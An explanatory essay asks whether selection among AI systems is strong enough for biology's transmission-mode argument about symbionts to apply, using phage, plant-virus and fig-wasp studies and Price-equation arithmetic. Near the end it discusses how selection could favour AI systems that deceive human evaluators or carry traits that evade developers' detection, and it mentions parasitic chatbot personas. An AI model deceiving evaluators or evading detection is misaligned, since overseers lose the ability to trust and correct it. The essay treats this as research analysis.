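# Whether Darwinian selection on AI systems is strong enough for transmission-mode arguments to apply

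## What the transmission-mode argument says and why it needs selection

Biologists use the transmission-mode argument to infer whether an organism that lives in or on other organisms will evolve to help or harm its hosts, based on how it gets from one host to the next. Some writers have applied the argument to artificial intelligence, treating AI systems as the organisms and human users as their hosts. Whether it holds there depends on whether natural selection does much to shape AI systems, as biologists can usually assume it does for organisms that live on hosts.

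A symbiosis is a close association in which one organism, the symbiont, lives with another, the host. Gerardo and Hurst (2017), in *Q&A*, reserve the word for associations that last a considerable part of the host's life, which excludes most of the microbes that cause infectious disease. *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli* uses a broader definition that includes any microorganism that needs a host for at least part of its life cycle. Under this definition, symbionts range from mutualists, which do the host more good than harm, to parasites, which do it more harm than good. A lineage, or line of descent, can move in either direction along that range.

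Transmission is vertical when a symbiont passes from a host to that host's own offspring, and horizontal when it passes between hosts that are not parent and offspring. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most animal and plant cells with energy, are the standard case of vertical transmission. A child gets them from its mother's egg. Their ancestors were free-living bacteria, but mitochondria can no longer live outside a host cell. Most of the genes they depend on have moved into the cell's nucleus, as *Inheritance through the cytoplasm* describes (Camus, Alexander-Lawrie and colleagues, 2022). Influenza viruses spread mainly horizontally. They pass to whoever is near enough, related or not, and a patient's later success in raising children makes almost no difference to how many copies of the virus exist.

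### The argument in steps

For a symbiont with only vertical transmission, the argument runs as follows.

1. The symbiont reaches a new host only when its present host has offspring.
2. Symbionts differ in what they do to their hosts, and hosts that get more help raise more offspring.
3. Variants that help therefore leave more copies than variants that do not.
4. The copies resemble their parents, so the helpful variants make up a larger share of each generation, until the population consists mostly of symbionts that are good for their hosts.

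*Spiroplasma* bacteria illustrate the third step. They live inside insects and reduce the damage done by worms, fungi and other insects. Hoffmann and Cooper (2024), in *Describing endosymbiont–host interactions within the parasitism–mutualism continuum*, write that the bacteria benefit from this protection only because it makes their host, and therefore their own transmission, more likely to persist. Camus and colleagues add that vertical transmission tends to reduce the number and mixing of strains inside each host, which reduces competition within the host. Current models suggest that this reduced competition matters more for the move towards mutualism than the link between transmission and host reproduction.

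The first step fails with horizontal transmission. A virus has to multiply inside its host to spread, and multiplying does damage. Up to a point, a variant that multiplies faster infects more people and also makes each of them sicker. Beyond that point it infects fewer, because patients who are dead or confined to bed meet few new hosts. *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?* describes this trade-off. So a horizontally transmitted symbiont can keep spreading despite doing harm that would make a vertically transmitted one die out, though selection doesn't favor the harm itself.

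Both halves of the contrast have exceptions. *The impact of transmission mode on the evolution of benefits* points out that mycorrhizal fungi on plant roots and the glowing bacteria of certain squid are mutualists even though they are transmitted horizontally. In at least one formal model, presented in *Vertical transmission does not always lead to benign pathogen–host associations*, vertically transmitted pathogens can remain harmful. Still, the tendency has appeared in the laboratory. In *Molecular causes of an evolutionary shift along the parasitism–mutualism continuum*, Herrera, Schuster and colleagues (2020) saw bacteria become more harmful to their amoeba hosts once the bacteria had to reach new hosts to survive.

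Biologists often state the conclusion in terms of interests, saying that under vertical transmission the symbiont's interests come to match the host's. An entity's interests, in the evolutionary sense, are the outcomes that raise its number of surviving copies, so a mitochondrion has interests even though it has no desires. The match can be partial. *Wolbachia*, a bacterium common in insects, is transmitted only through females, and some strains kill the male embryos of infected mothers. Males can't pass the bacterium on, so harming them does little to reduce its spread. More exactly, then, the symbiont's interests match the success of whichever hosts pass on its copies.

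It is easy to attribute interests to things, and doing so can mislead. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich observe in *The Selfish Machine?* that one could describe the genes of cocker spaniels as manipulating dog breeders through floppy ears. The description is not strictly wrong, but it explains nothing more than that breeders like floppy ears. An AI system's statements about what it wants can also mislead. *Persona Parasitology*, a post on the forum LessWrong about chatbot characters that seem to spread from user to user, treats the copied pattern of information as the parasite and the character as a symptom of it. On this view, a character could express a sincere wish for peaceful coexistence while the pattern behind it spread in ways that harmed its users.

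### Three conditions for selection

Steps two to four are an ordinary case of evolution by natural selection, and they need whatever natural selection needs. The usual statement comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

- Variation: individuals in the population differ in their traits.
- Differential reproduction: individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
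- Heredity: parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations.

Lewontin's third condition needs correcting, because the trait has to pass from parent to offspring but success in breeding does not. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) imagines a population in which tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families. Average height rises in the next generation even if tall and short individuals in that generation breed equally well. Lewontin's later version requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* reproduces a passage in which he called the three conditions "necessary as well as sufficient".

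These conditions are easy to meet. Inheritance can work by any mechanism, including culture. Resources don't have to be scarce. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster. Selection can also act on things that aren't alive. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, who supplied RNA molecules with an enzyme that copies them. In the presence of a chemical that interferes with copying, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. At those rates, a mixture that starts half and half holds more than a thousand resistant molecules for every ordinary one after 41 minutes. Without the chemical, both kinds doubled every minute, so there was no selection between them, even though the mutant still passed on its resistance.

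The same thing can happen to a symbiont, and a small example shows how it affects the transmission-mode argument. Suppose a symbiont with strictly vertical transmission has two variants, a helper and an idler, each living in half of the hosts. Hosts with a helper raise three offspring, and hosts with an idler raise two. After one generation, helpers live in 60% of hosts. The ratio of helpers to idlers grows by half each generation, so helpers spread as the argument predicts, reaching 88% of hosts after five generations and 98% after ten.

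Now suppose the helper makes its host more comfortable but no more fertile, so that every host raises two offspring. Helpers stay at 50% permanently. Transmission is as vertical as before, but it has no effect because the two variants leave equal numbers of copies.

Or suppose that helpers' hosts do raise three offspring for every two raised by idlers' hosts, but the symbiont in each young host is equally likely to be a helper or an idler, whatever its parent was. Helpers' hosts now produce 60% of the offspring, but only half the offspring of either kind of host carry helpers, so helpers again make up 50% of the total. Because the copies do not resemble their parents, the advantage helpers gain in each generation disappears in the next.

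The horizontal case also depends on selection. If a fast-multiplying virus infects three new people for every two that a mild one infects, the fast virus takes over by the same arithmetic. If both infect two, selection doesn't favour the more harmful virus. So when selection is weak, the argument gives no reason to expect a horizontally spreading partner to turn harmful or a vertically transmitted one to turn helpful.

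In a variation of the example that matters a good deal for AI, an outside process reworks every new symbiont so that nine in ten are helpers regardless of parentage. Helpers rise from 50% to 90% in one generation under either route of transmission. An observer who saw only the result might wrongly credit vertical transmission. If the outside process only nudges the copies, and they still partly resemble their parents, then selection and the nudging both contribute. Godfrey-Smith allows that selection can operate on variation that already leans in a useful direction, but adds that it may then explain less than when variation is random.

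### The AI version

When the argument is applied to AI, the AI system is the symbiont, and the person, family or firm that uses it is the host. If a system were copied only when its users prospered, variants that served users well would leave more copies, and selection would favour them. The biologist Paul Rainey has sketched one such arrangement in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), in which children receive AI devices loaded with what their parents' devices have learned. Horizontal transmission would instead favour more harmful systems. *Persona Parasitology* predicts that chatbot characters which get people to post a lot on the internet will prove much more harmful than characters in a long private relationship with one user.

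### How AI systems are made, copied and replaced

To judge any of this one has to know what could count as reproduction for an AI system, and the biological picture does not transfer neatly. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, consists of a very long list of numbers, the weights, and a program that uses them to turn input text into output text. Developers begin with pretraining. They run the model over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and at each point have it predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word; *LLMs roleplay characters* gives a plain account. A quantity called the loss, L, measures how far off the predictions are. For each weight w, the training software works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

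new w = w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Pretraining repeats this step, called a gradient update, a very large number of times, changing a single set of weights in place. On the face of it, there is no population of competing models in which some leave more copies than others.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a pretrained model as a predictive model that can simulate a vast range of real and fictional characters, including the assistant that users meet. Developers bring that character forward by fine-tuning, which means making further gradient updates on a smaller set of chosen examples, or on rewards for good answers. They then deploy the model by loading identical copies of its weights onto many machines, each of which serves many users. After some months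 the developer releases a successor and eventually withdraws the old model. The successor may start from the old weights or from fresh random ones, but it will usually share much of its predecessor's training data and method. Developers may keep the weights of a withdrawn model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet in July 2025, and *The alignment problem is upstream of the model* reports that the company later committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released.

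The most literal candidate for reproduction in this process is copying weights from one machine to another. Heredity is then perfect, but as a commenter on *Persona Parasitology* noted, error-free copying produces no new variants. Selection could still act on existing models if some ran on far more machines than others, but only until one model had displaced the rest. Fine-tuning looks more like biological descent. When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can fine-tune them to produce models that are similar to the original but not identical. The thing being copied might instead be smaller than a model, such as a passage of text that brings out a certain character and that users share with one another.

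The succession of commercial models, which is what most people mean when they speak of AI evolving, fits Darwinian selection least well. Boudry and Friederich point out that GPT-5 came from human decisions about which systems to develop, approve and release, not from GPT-4 making slightly different copies of itself. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes today's language models as showing "persistence without descent". He compares the way they accumulate improvements through retraining to Lamarckian inheritance, in which a parent passes on traits it acquired during its life.

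People disagree about whether selection nonetheless significantly shapes AI systems. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, and that systems which are more accurate, cheaper or better at preserving themselves are likely to displace the others. Boudry and Friederich grant that the conditions hold in a minimal sense, but think little follows from this while people choose both the changes and the survivors. In the comments under *Persona Parasitology*, one reader holds that gradient descent produces these models and that there are essentially no reproductive loops for selection to act on. Another replies that Darwin still applies, since popular models bring their makers resources, and the makers then reuse similar methods and data. Both sides can accept that companies drop models that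 fail and that engineers build toward chosen goals, but they disagree about how much of the change in AI systems comes from each.

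## How transmission route changes a symbiont when selection is strong

Biologists have tested the transmission-mode argument by changing how a symbiont reaches new hosts and measuring its effect on those hosts some generations later. Several of these experiments quickly produced large changes, mostly in the direction the argument predicts. Conditions in all of them allowed strong selection. A small model helps separate the effect of transmission route from the effect of selection strength.

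### A minimal model

The model is an illustration, and its numbers describe no real organism. A share V of a symbiont's new copies passes through the host's own offspring, and the rest, 1 − V, goes to strangers. Variants differ in how much harm they do, written h, where 0 means none and 1 the most possible. Harm raises infection of strangers by a·h, since a symbiont that multiplies faster sheds more copies, and it cuts the host's reproduction by c·h. A variant's fitness W, the number of copies it leaves compared with a harmless variant, adds up the two routes:

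W = V(1 − c·h) + (1 − V)(1 + a·h) = 1 + h[(1 − V)a − Vc]

Selection favours harm when the term in square brackets is positive, that is, when V is below a/(a + c). With a = 0.4 and c = 0.6, the threshold is 0.4, so harm spreads if fewer than 40% of new copies pass through the host's offspring. The table shows a harmful variant with h = 0.5 competing with a harmless one.

| V | W of the harmful variant | What happens to it |
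|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | Rises from 1% of the population to half in about 25 generations |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | Rises from 1% to half in about 48 generations |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | Stays where it is |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | Falls from half to 1% in about 16 generations |

Selection can remove harm even when transmission is only partly vertical, but the direction depends on how steeply infection of strangers rises with harm (a) as well as on V. If a is 1.8 instead of 0.4, with c still at 0.6, the threshold for V rises to 0.75. A symbiont that gets 60% of its copies through the host's offspring would then become more harmful instead of less.

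For given values of a and c, V fixes the direction of change. Whether anything changes, and how fast, depends on heritable variation in h. In a population where h varies continuously, the average moves each generation by

change in average h = H × [(1 − V)a − Vc] × (variance of h) ÷ (average W)

where H is the fraction of a parent's difference from the population average that its copies inherit. (This is a special case of the Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change.) Go back to a = 0.4 and c = 0.6, and suppose V is 0.9, the average h is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2, which makes the variance 0.04. With perfect inheritance, average harm falls by about 0.027 in one generation. If copies inherit only a tenth of their parent's difference, it falls by 0.0027. If all the symbionts are alike it doesn't fall at all, even though 90% of transmission is vertical. Selection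 also uses up variation as losing variants disappear, so a long run of change needs mutation or some other source of new variants.

One feature of the model is plainly unrealistic. Because infection rises in a straight line with h, selection that favours any harm favours as much as possible. The standard trade-off model of virulence, which is the biologists' word for the harm a parasite does to its host, replaces the line with a curve. For a parasite that spreads horizontally, its measure of fitness is R₀, the number of new infections that one infected host causes among susceptible hosts:

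R₀ = β/(u + α)

Here β is the rate at which the host infects others, α is the extra death rate the parasite causes, and u is the death rate from everything else. If β grows as the square root of α, R₀ peaks where α equals u, and selection favors an intermediate level of harm. If β grows in proportion to α, R₀ keeps rising as α increases. Ebert and Bull (2003), in *Challenging the trade-off model for the evolution of virulence*, point out that an intermediate optimum requires the curve of β against α to flatten, and that biologists had rarely noted this condition or supported it with data.

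### Experiments on viruses of bacteria

Filamentous phages, viruses that infect bacteria without killing them, are convenient for these experiments. An infected cell releases thousands of new viruses that can infect other cells, and when it divides, its daughters inherit the infection. An experimenter can allow or prevent horizontal transmission by controlling whether the viruses meet uninfected bacteria.

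James Bull, Ian Molineux and William Rice ran the classic experiment on this in 1991. Their phages carried genes for antibiotic resistance, so a bacterium growing in the antibiotic depended on its phage. When the phages could multiply only as their hosts divided, selection favoured variants that let the host grow faster. When the phages could also infect new hosts, these less harmful variants lost that advantage. *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli* cites the work as showing that such phages can evolve to give bacteria greater benefits through serial transfer, in which a small sample of a culture is repeatedly moved into fresh medium. A laboratory culture can hold hundreds of millions of bacteria, so new mutants arise constantly, and under vertical transmission any difference in host growth immediately affects the number of phages. The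 experimenters controlled the transmission route and the antibiotic, but did not select or edit the phages themselves.

Bull later worked with Joel Sachs on two phages, f1 and IKe, that had to share the same bacteria. According to the science writer Carl Zimmer, sharing was bad for both viruses at first, but after 50 rounds f1 was producing 50 times as many copies as before and IKe 1,000 times as many. By about round 20, IKe had lost the ability to make its own protein coat and was using f1's, and the two genomes often shared one shell. Both partners were viruses, rather than a virus and its host, but the same logic applies because each could leave copies only if the other did.

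The M13 experiment gave a less tidy result. It ran 18 replicate populations in each treatment for 20 transfers. Each transfer diluted the bacteria about a hundredfold, and they regrew by dividing, so the experiment lasted roughly 130 bacterial generations. The treatments differed in how many uninfected bacteria the experimenters added at each transfer: none, about 1% of the starting population, about 50%, or, in a treatment where only the phage could evolve, all of it. M13 sped up its host's growth in these conditions from the beginning. The fastest-growing infected bacteria at the end came from the treatments that allowed both routes, although the simple argument predicts that more horizontal transmission should erode the growth benefit.

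But when the experimenters put the evolved phages into the original strain of bacteria, the phages no longer helped. They had become worse partners, roughly as the argument predicts. The bacteria that evolved with them had also changed, apparently in ways that more than made up for this, so measuring only the pairs that evolved together would have hidden the change in the phages.

A symbiont that spreads only vertically may become less harmful, but it may also fail to persist. In the treatment that received no new hosts, the experimenters could recover no phage from 15 of the 18 populations at the end. Dividing bacteria sometimes lose M13 by chance, and when horizontal infection is rare, few of them are reinfected. That would explain the result, though the phage might instead have stayed in the cells and lost the ability to make infectious particles.

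### Plant viruses and jellyfish algae

Stewart, Logsdon and Kelley (2005), in *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of Virulence*, tested both transmission routes on barley stripe mosaic virus. They passed the virus horizontally, from plant to plant, for four generations, and then only vertically, from parent plants to their offspring, for three. During the horizontal phase, the virus's ability to infect new plants nearly doubled and the harm it did nearly tripled. During the vertical phase, harm fell by 40% and transmission to offspring improved by 16%. The vertical phase therefore reversed only part of the increase in harm, leaving it at roughly 1.7 or 1.8 times the original level.

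This is about as fast as such changes get. The virus has RNA genes, which viruses copy with many errors, and one infected plant holds an enormous number of virus particles. A few plant generations therefore include many rounds of viral copying, with plenty of variation. Each phase of the experiment also closed one transmission route completely, which pushed V to 0 or 1 and made selection as one-sided as possible.

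The trade-off also appeared, since viruses adapted to one route did worse on the other. However, Stewart and colleagues found no correlation between the concentration of virus in a plant and the harm to it, so the usual explanation, that harm comes from faster multiplication, doesn't seem to be right for this virus. The model above is still consistent with that finding, because it requires only that harm and infection be linked for some reason.

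Pagán, Montes and colleagues (2014), in *Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced Virulence in a Plant Virus*, did a similar experiment with three strains of cucumber mosaic virus in the small weed *Arabidopsis thaliana*. According to a review, *Vertical and horizontal transmission of plant viruses*, vertical passage made the virus better at getting into seeds, less harmful, and slower to multiply inside the plant. Horizontal passage changed neither harm nor multiplication. Opening the horizontal route was therefore not enough to make the virus more harmful, perhaps because it already spread between plants about as well as it could, or because it had no useful variation left for spreading better.

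The plants also evolved to be more resistant. Pagán and colleagues distinguished the two changes by testing the evolved viruses in both the original plants and descendants of the plants used in the experiment. Otherwise, some of the plants' increased resistance would have looked like lower virulence in the virus.

Vertical passage can also lower virulence by weakening competition among strains inside a host. *Narrow Bottlenecks Affect Pea Seedborne Mosaic Virus Populations during Vertical Seed Transmission* found that very few virus particles start the infection in a new seedling. When only one or two do, the viruses inside a plant are nearly identical. The study draws on an earlier model in which such bottlenecks alone lead to much lower virulence under vertical transmission. So a drop in harm after vertical passage in a plant experiment may not be due entirely to the virus's dependence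 on the host's seeds to spread.

Algae that live inside jellyfish feed their hosts even though, in nature, they mostly reach new hosts through the water, which is a puzzle for the argument. Working with the upside-down jellyfish, Sachs and Thomas Wilcox made the algae infect unrelated jellyfish in one treatment and let them pass only from parent to offspring in the other. The project was meant to test two explanations, according to its grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding. Under partner fidelity, repeated interactions between the same two partners favour helpful ones. Under partner choice, hosts reward algae that help and punish algae that don't.

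In Sachs and Wilcox's experiment, published in 2006, the algae that had to move between unrelated hosts multiplied faster, spread out of their hosts more, and did them more harm. A single jellyfish holds a large, dividing population of algae, which gave selection plenty to act on. The experimenters again enforced a route without choosing among the algae. The result supports the transmission-mode argument under forced conditions, but it also means that something besides vertical transmission must keep the wild algae helpful.

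### Nematodes in fig wasps

Experiments like these last weeks or years. To study longer periods, biologists have to compare species. Allen Herre's 1993 comparison of nematode worms that parasitise fig wasps in Panama is among the best-known examples. A female wasp enters a fig, pollinates it, lays eggs and dies there. If she carries nematodes, they consume her body, mate and lay their own eggs in the fig, and the young worms climb onto young wasps that are leaving. When only one wasp has laid eggs in a fig, the young worms can leave only on her offspring, so transmission is vertical. When several wasps have laid eggs there, the young worms can also leave on the offspring of other wasps.

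Wasp species differ a good deal in how often mothers share figs, which is close to a natural measure of V. Herre counted the offspring of infected and uninfected wasps in 11 species, each with its own species of nematode. In the four species where at least 90% of broods had a single mother, infected wasps had between 97% and 101% as many offspring as uninfected ones. In the two species where fewer than a third of broods had a single mother, infected wasps had 84% and 89% as many. The rank correlation between the proportion of single-mother broods and the relative number of offspring of infected wasps was 0.91.

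Comparisons of this kind are usually weak because the species differ in many other ways. Here all the species live in nearly the same way, which removes some rival explanations. However, Herre treated the 11 pairs as independent before anyone had fully worked out how they were related. Sharing a fig opens the horizontal route, but it also mixes unrelated worms in the same place. In Herre's simulations, competition between different worm genotypes inside one host was the critical factor in raising virulence.

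Figs, wasps and nematodes have been associated for perhaps 40 million years, according to a news report in *Science* (1993), so the worms had plenty of time to respond. Their relatives are mostly harmless to their hosts, so the ancestor was probably mild and some lines became more harmful. This counts against an older belief that parasites become mild given enough time, which Ebert and Bull (2008) say the field has abandoned.

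### Where the route predicts less

In 2003 Bull, whose phage experiments had supplied some of the best evidence, warned against relying on it too heavily. He and Dieter Ebert were criticizing a proposal to make diseases milder by reducing their opportunities to spread. They found that many experiments failed to produce the expected response even where harm and transmission were linked. Most of the successful ones either compared extremes, such as purely vertical transmission against a great deal of horizontal transmission, or produced weak responses. In one case the change was visible only after careful removal of the variation between measurements.

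Their explanation is that selection on harm is weak, because a change in transmission acts on harm only indirectly, through the genetic link between the two. If variants that differ by 10% in transmission differ on average by only 1% in harm, selection that shifts transmission by 10% will shift harm by about 1%. Harm changes in the predicted direction, but too little to matter over a few decades.

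For some diseases the link hardly exists. Untreated HIV kills nearly everyone it infects, but deaths peak about ten years after infection, and there is indirect evidence that most of the transmission that matters happens within months of infection. A death that late prevents few new infections. Poliovirus lives in the gut, where more than 99% of infections cause no symptoms, and it causes paralysis only when it enters the nervous system. In the model's terms, a and c are both close to zero for this kind of harm, and changing V has very little effect.

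Ebert and Bull were also sceptical of striking single cases. Paul Ewald, who did most to popularise this way of thinking about disease, had suggested that the 1918 influenza became so deadly because crowded trenches let it spread from men too sick to move. They replied that the 1918 virus was also the first of its type to reach people with no protective antibodies against it, and that crowded, unsanitary places have not produced another like it since.

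Virulence can still evolve quickly, and Ebert and Bull's later chapter gives live vaccines as an example. Before genetic engineering, vaccine makers grew a dangerous microbe in laboratory cultures until it adapted to them and, as a side effect, grew poorly in people. The method worked for measles, mumps and yellow fever, among others. The weakened polio virus in the oral vaccine has sometimes started spreading between people again, recovered its virulence, and caused local epidemics. Virulence can rise or fall quickly when a change in conditions strongly affects the microbe's growth. A modest change in how often hosts meet usually has a weaker effect.

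Vaccination changed what selection favoured in the diphtheria bacterium. Some strains make a toxin that inflames the throat, which probably helps them grow and spread. The vaccine makes people immune to the toxin, so strains no longer benefit from making it. Toxin-producing strains became rarer where vaccination was widespread and returned when coverage fell in the former Soviet Union, although the transmission mode stayed the same throughout.

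### Exceptions in the theory

Ewald originally claimed, in the 1980s, that the transmission route determines where a symbiont falls between parasitism and mutualism. If so, helpful inherited symbionts should spread to every host and harmful ones should vanish. But Bibian and colleagues (2016) point out that in nature, biologists mostly find a mixture of hosts with and without the symbiont.

Imperfect inheritance can limit the spread of a helpful symbiont, or eliminate it, when it passes only from parent to offspring. Suppose hosts with the symbiont raise 1.5 times as many offspring as hosts without it, but only 90% of those offspring inherit it. The symbiont will spread until 70% of hosts carry it, at which point failed inheritance cancels out its advantage. If fewer than two-thirds of the offspring inherited it, it would die out.

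*The Evolution of Virulence in Pathogens with Vertical and Horizontal Transmission* (Lipsitch, Siller and Nowak, 1996) modelled parasites that use both routes. As expected, more vertical transmission always led to lower virulence when harm was linked to horizontal spread. But more opportunity for horizontal transmission also lowered virulence in the long run, contrary to earlier theory. A parasite that spreads easily between unrelated hosts infects much of the population, so few uninfected hosts remain and a larger share of new infections passes from parent to offspring. V therefore depends partly on how common the parasite has become, although the simple model treats it as fixed.

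In the same model, a harmful parasite that was only transmitted vertically could persist if it protected its host against something worse. Lipsitch and colleagues concluded that parasites do not fall on a single scale from harmful and horizontally transmitted to harmless and vertically transmitted.

Kevin Foster and Tom Wenseleers built a more general model of mutualism in 2006. In their model, help evolves more easily when the helper loses little compared with what it gets back, when the same partners or their descendants stay together long enough for those benefits to return, and when the symbionts in one host are closely related. Relatedness matters because a symbiont that holds back leaves more of the host for its own kind if its neighbors are identical copies, while in a mixed group a faster variant takes what it leaves. The transmission route matters mainly because vertical transmission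 often produces both long partnerships and close relatedness, though other arrangements can too.

*The impact of transmission mode on the evolution of benefits* describes how horizontal transmission can even favour helpful symbionts, for example when hosts choose helpful partners or when one gene affects both the benefit and the spread. Bacterial plasmids, small loops of DNA that can pass from cell to cell, often carry antibiotic resistance, and how much resistance a plasmid gives can have a strong positive correlation with how fast it transfers. In the model, this correlation makes *a* negative, so harm reduces infection of strangers as well as the host's reproduction, and selection works against harm at every value of *V*.

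The opposite exception is a symbiont that harms its host despite strictly vertical transmission, as the male-killing strains of *Wolbachia* described earlier do. Suppose an uninfected insect raises ten daughters and ten sons. A strain that kills the sons leaves more food for the daughters, so 11 daughters survive instead of ten. The host has 45% fewer surviving offspring, but the strain still benefits because only daughters can pass it on, and there are 10% more of them.

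### What an AI population would need

The cases in which a change of transmission route clearly changed a symbiont shared several features. A population of AI systems would need the same features for the argument to apply about as strongly.

- Many symbionts existed at once and made copies separately, so that some could leave more than others.
- They met Lewontin's three conditions with respect to the help or harm they did to their hosts, and new variants kept arising.
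- The route stayed the same for enough rounds of copying. Three or four plant generations were enough for the barley virus, but only because its experimenters had shut the other route completely.
- No one rewrote the symbionts between rounds to make them more helpful or less.

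## How to compare selection with other causes of change

AI developers rewrite their systems between versions, so selection can explain at most part of how those systems change. The Price equation, which the previous section used in a special case, separates the change due to selection from the change due to other causes.

### The Price equation

The Price equation compares a population of parents with the population of their offspring. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner 2020) shows that the equation follows from definitions alone.

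1. Give each parent a trait value z. For an AI system, z could be the harm it does to its users.
2. Divide each parent's number of offspring by the average number. The result is its relative fitness, w. A parent with w = 1.2 leaves 20% more offspring than average, and w averages 1 across all parents.
3. Write Δz for the difference between a parent and the average of its own offspring, so that those offspring average z + Δz.
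4. Parents with more offspring count for more in the new population. Its average is therefore the average, over all parents, of w × (z + Δz).
5. Subtract the old average of z. What remains is [average of w × z − average of z] + average of w × Δz.

Because w averages 1, the part in square brackets is the covariance of w and z, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. So

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + average of (w × Δz)

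The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The rest is the transmission term, the average difference between parents and their offspring, with larger families counting for more. (It has nothing to do with whether a symbiont spreads vertically or horizontally.)

The earlier example of helpers and idlers shows how to divide a change between selection and transmission. A helper scores 1, an idler scores 0, and half the hosts carry each. Helpers leave three copies for every two that idlers leave, so the relative fitness is 1.2 for helpers and 0.8 for idlers, and the selection term is 0.1. If copying is faithful, the transmission term is zero and helpers go from 50% to 60%. If the copies don't resemble their parents at all, the transmission term is −0.1 and helpers stay at 50%. If an outside process makes nine in ten of all new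 symbionts helpers, helpers go from 50% to 90%, and selection accounts for 0.1 of the 0.4 rise and transmission for 0.3.

That last split is misleading, because the outside process would have produced 90% helpers even if both variants had left equal numbers of copies. The equation divides a change into two parts but doesn't show what would have happened without one of them. Gardner's account of natural selection avoids this particular problem by counting only the heritable part of a trait. Nothing is heritable in the reworked population, so the whole 0.4 belongs in the transmission term.

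Some critics think the Price equation is empty. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer's joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner accepts that it predicts nothing by itself, but values it as a general definition of selection. To apply it to AI, someone still has to measure or estimate the quantities that go into it.

Gradient training goes in the transmission term. When a developer updates a single set of weights in place, one parent has one descendant, so w is 1 and the covariance is zero however much the model changes. Fine-tuning also adds to the transmission term, because it makes a derived model differ from its parent. Redesign is the extreme case of this kind of change, and its Δz can be very large. The selection term can be nonzero only if some models get more derived versions than others. This accounting treats the whole model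 as the individual. Counting something smaller, such as the answers a model tries during reinforcement learning, could move some of the change into the selection term.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the equation for biological evolution, in which the second term reflects mutation, and then builds a different model for AI systems that design their own successors. In that model, lines of descent move outward along a branching tree of possible programs and never return to an earlier program. Harris expects AI redesign to be strongly directed, unlike random mutation, and to produce systems that may have little in common with their parents. People still control which lines grow, because they decide how much computing power each system's descendants get.

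### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates for any real system. In the symbiont model from the previous section, when a fifth of copies pass through the host's offspring, a variant that does harm h has fitness W = 1 + 0.2h. If average harm is 0.5 with a variance of 0.01, most variants have harm between 0.4 and 0.6, and average fitness is 1.1.

A covariance equals the slope of the best-fitting straight line multiplied by the variance. The selection term is therefore 0.2 × 0.01 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.0018. Selection favours harm, but at this rate it would take about 55 generations to raise the average from 0.5 to 0.6.

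Now suppose that developers retrain each generation and remove a tenth of its harm. The transmission term is about −0.05, more than 27 times the size of the selection term, and average harm drops to 0.45 in one generation. The drops shrink as harm falls, while selection keeps adding about 0.002 per generation. The two effects balance when harm is near 0.02, so selection only keeps harm slightly above zero.

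But if developers can't detect the trait and training happens not to change it, the same weak selection is unopposed and adds about 0.18 over 100 generations.

| Case | Selection term | Transmission term | Average harm after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training removes a tenth of the harm each time | +0.0018 | −0.05 | About 0.02 |
| Training leaves the trait alone, and new variants keep the variance at 0.01 | +0.0018 | 0 | About 0.68 |
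| Training leaves the trait alone, and there are only two variants, with harm of 0.4 and 0.6 | +0.0018 at first | 0 | About 0.59 |

In the last row harm can never pass 0.6, the level of the worse variant.

How far training outweighs selection depends on the assumptions. If the variance were 0.09 instead of 0.01, selection would be nine times as strong, and the effect of training would be only about three times as large as that of selection. If the variance were still 0.01 but training removed only 0.36% of the harm per generation, the two effects would initially cancel out.

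Whether selection or training shapes AI more therefore depends on the trait. A developer might train hard against rude answers, which are easy to spot, and never measure whether a model makes its users slightly more dependent on it. Selection could be equally weak on both traits and still matter only for dependence.

Boudry and Friederich doubt that this leaves much room for harmful evolution. They argue that a selfish trait would have to build up over many generations of AI systems without the designers noticing and selecting against it at any stage, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that. The example partly supports them, because a rise of 0.0018 from one version to the next would be easy to miss, but someone who compared the newest systems with much older ones might notice a rise of 0.18. Their argument is weakest for traits that interfere with detection. Harris shows that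 if deceiving human evaluators adds to a system's reproductive success on top of its real ability, selection will favour both ability and deception. To reduce this risk, Harris suggests allocating resources by performance on well-defined computational tasks instead of by human judgement.

### What else weakens selection

Even when training leaves a trait alone, selection can be weak compared with chance. Gardner defines fitness as an expected value so that luck in who reproduces doesn't count as selection, but luck still changes real populations, an effect biologists call drift. If luck decides which of N variants get copied, the average typically moves by the standard deviation divided by the square root of N. With ten variants and the standard deviation of 0.1 used above, that is about 0.03 a generation, or 17 times the change from selection. Over 100 generations, if the variance persists,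 drift would typically move average harm up or down by about 0.3, which could easily hide the 0.18 from selection. With a thousand variants, it would typically move the average by only 0.03 over the same period. Drift is therefore a serious problem for any claim about selection among the few leading commercial models, and a much smaller one for populations of thousands of copied prompts or fine-tuned models.

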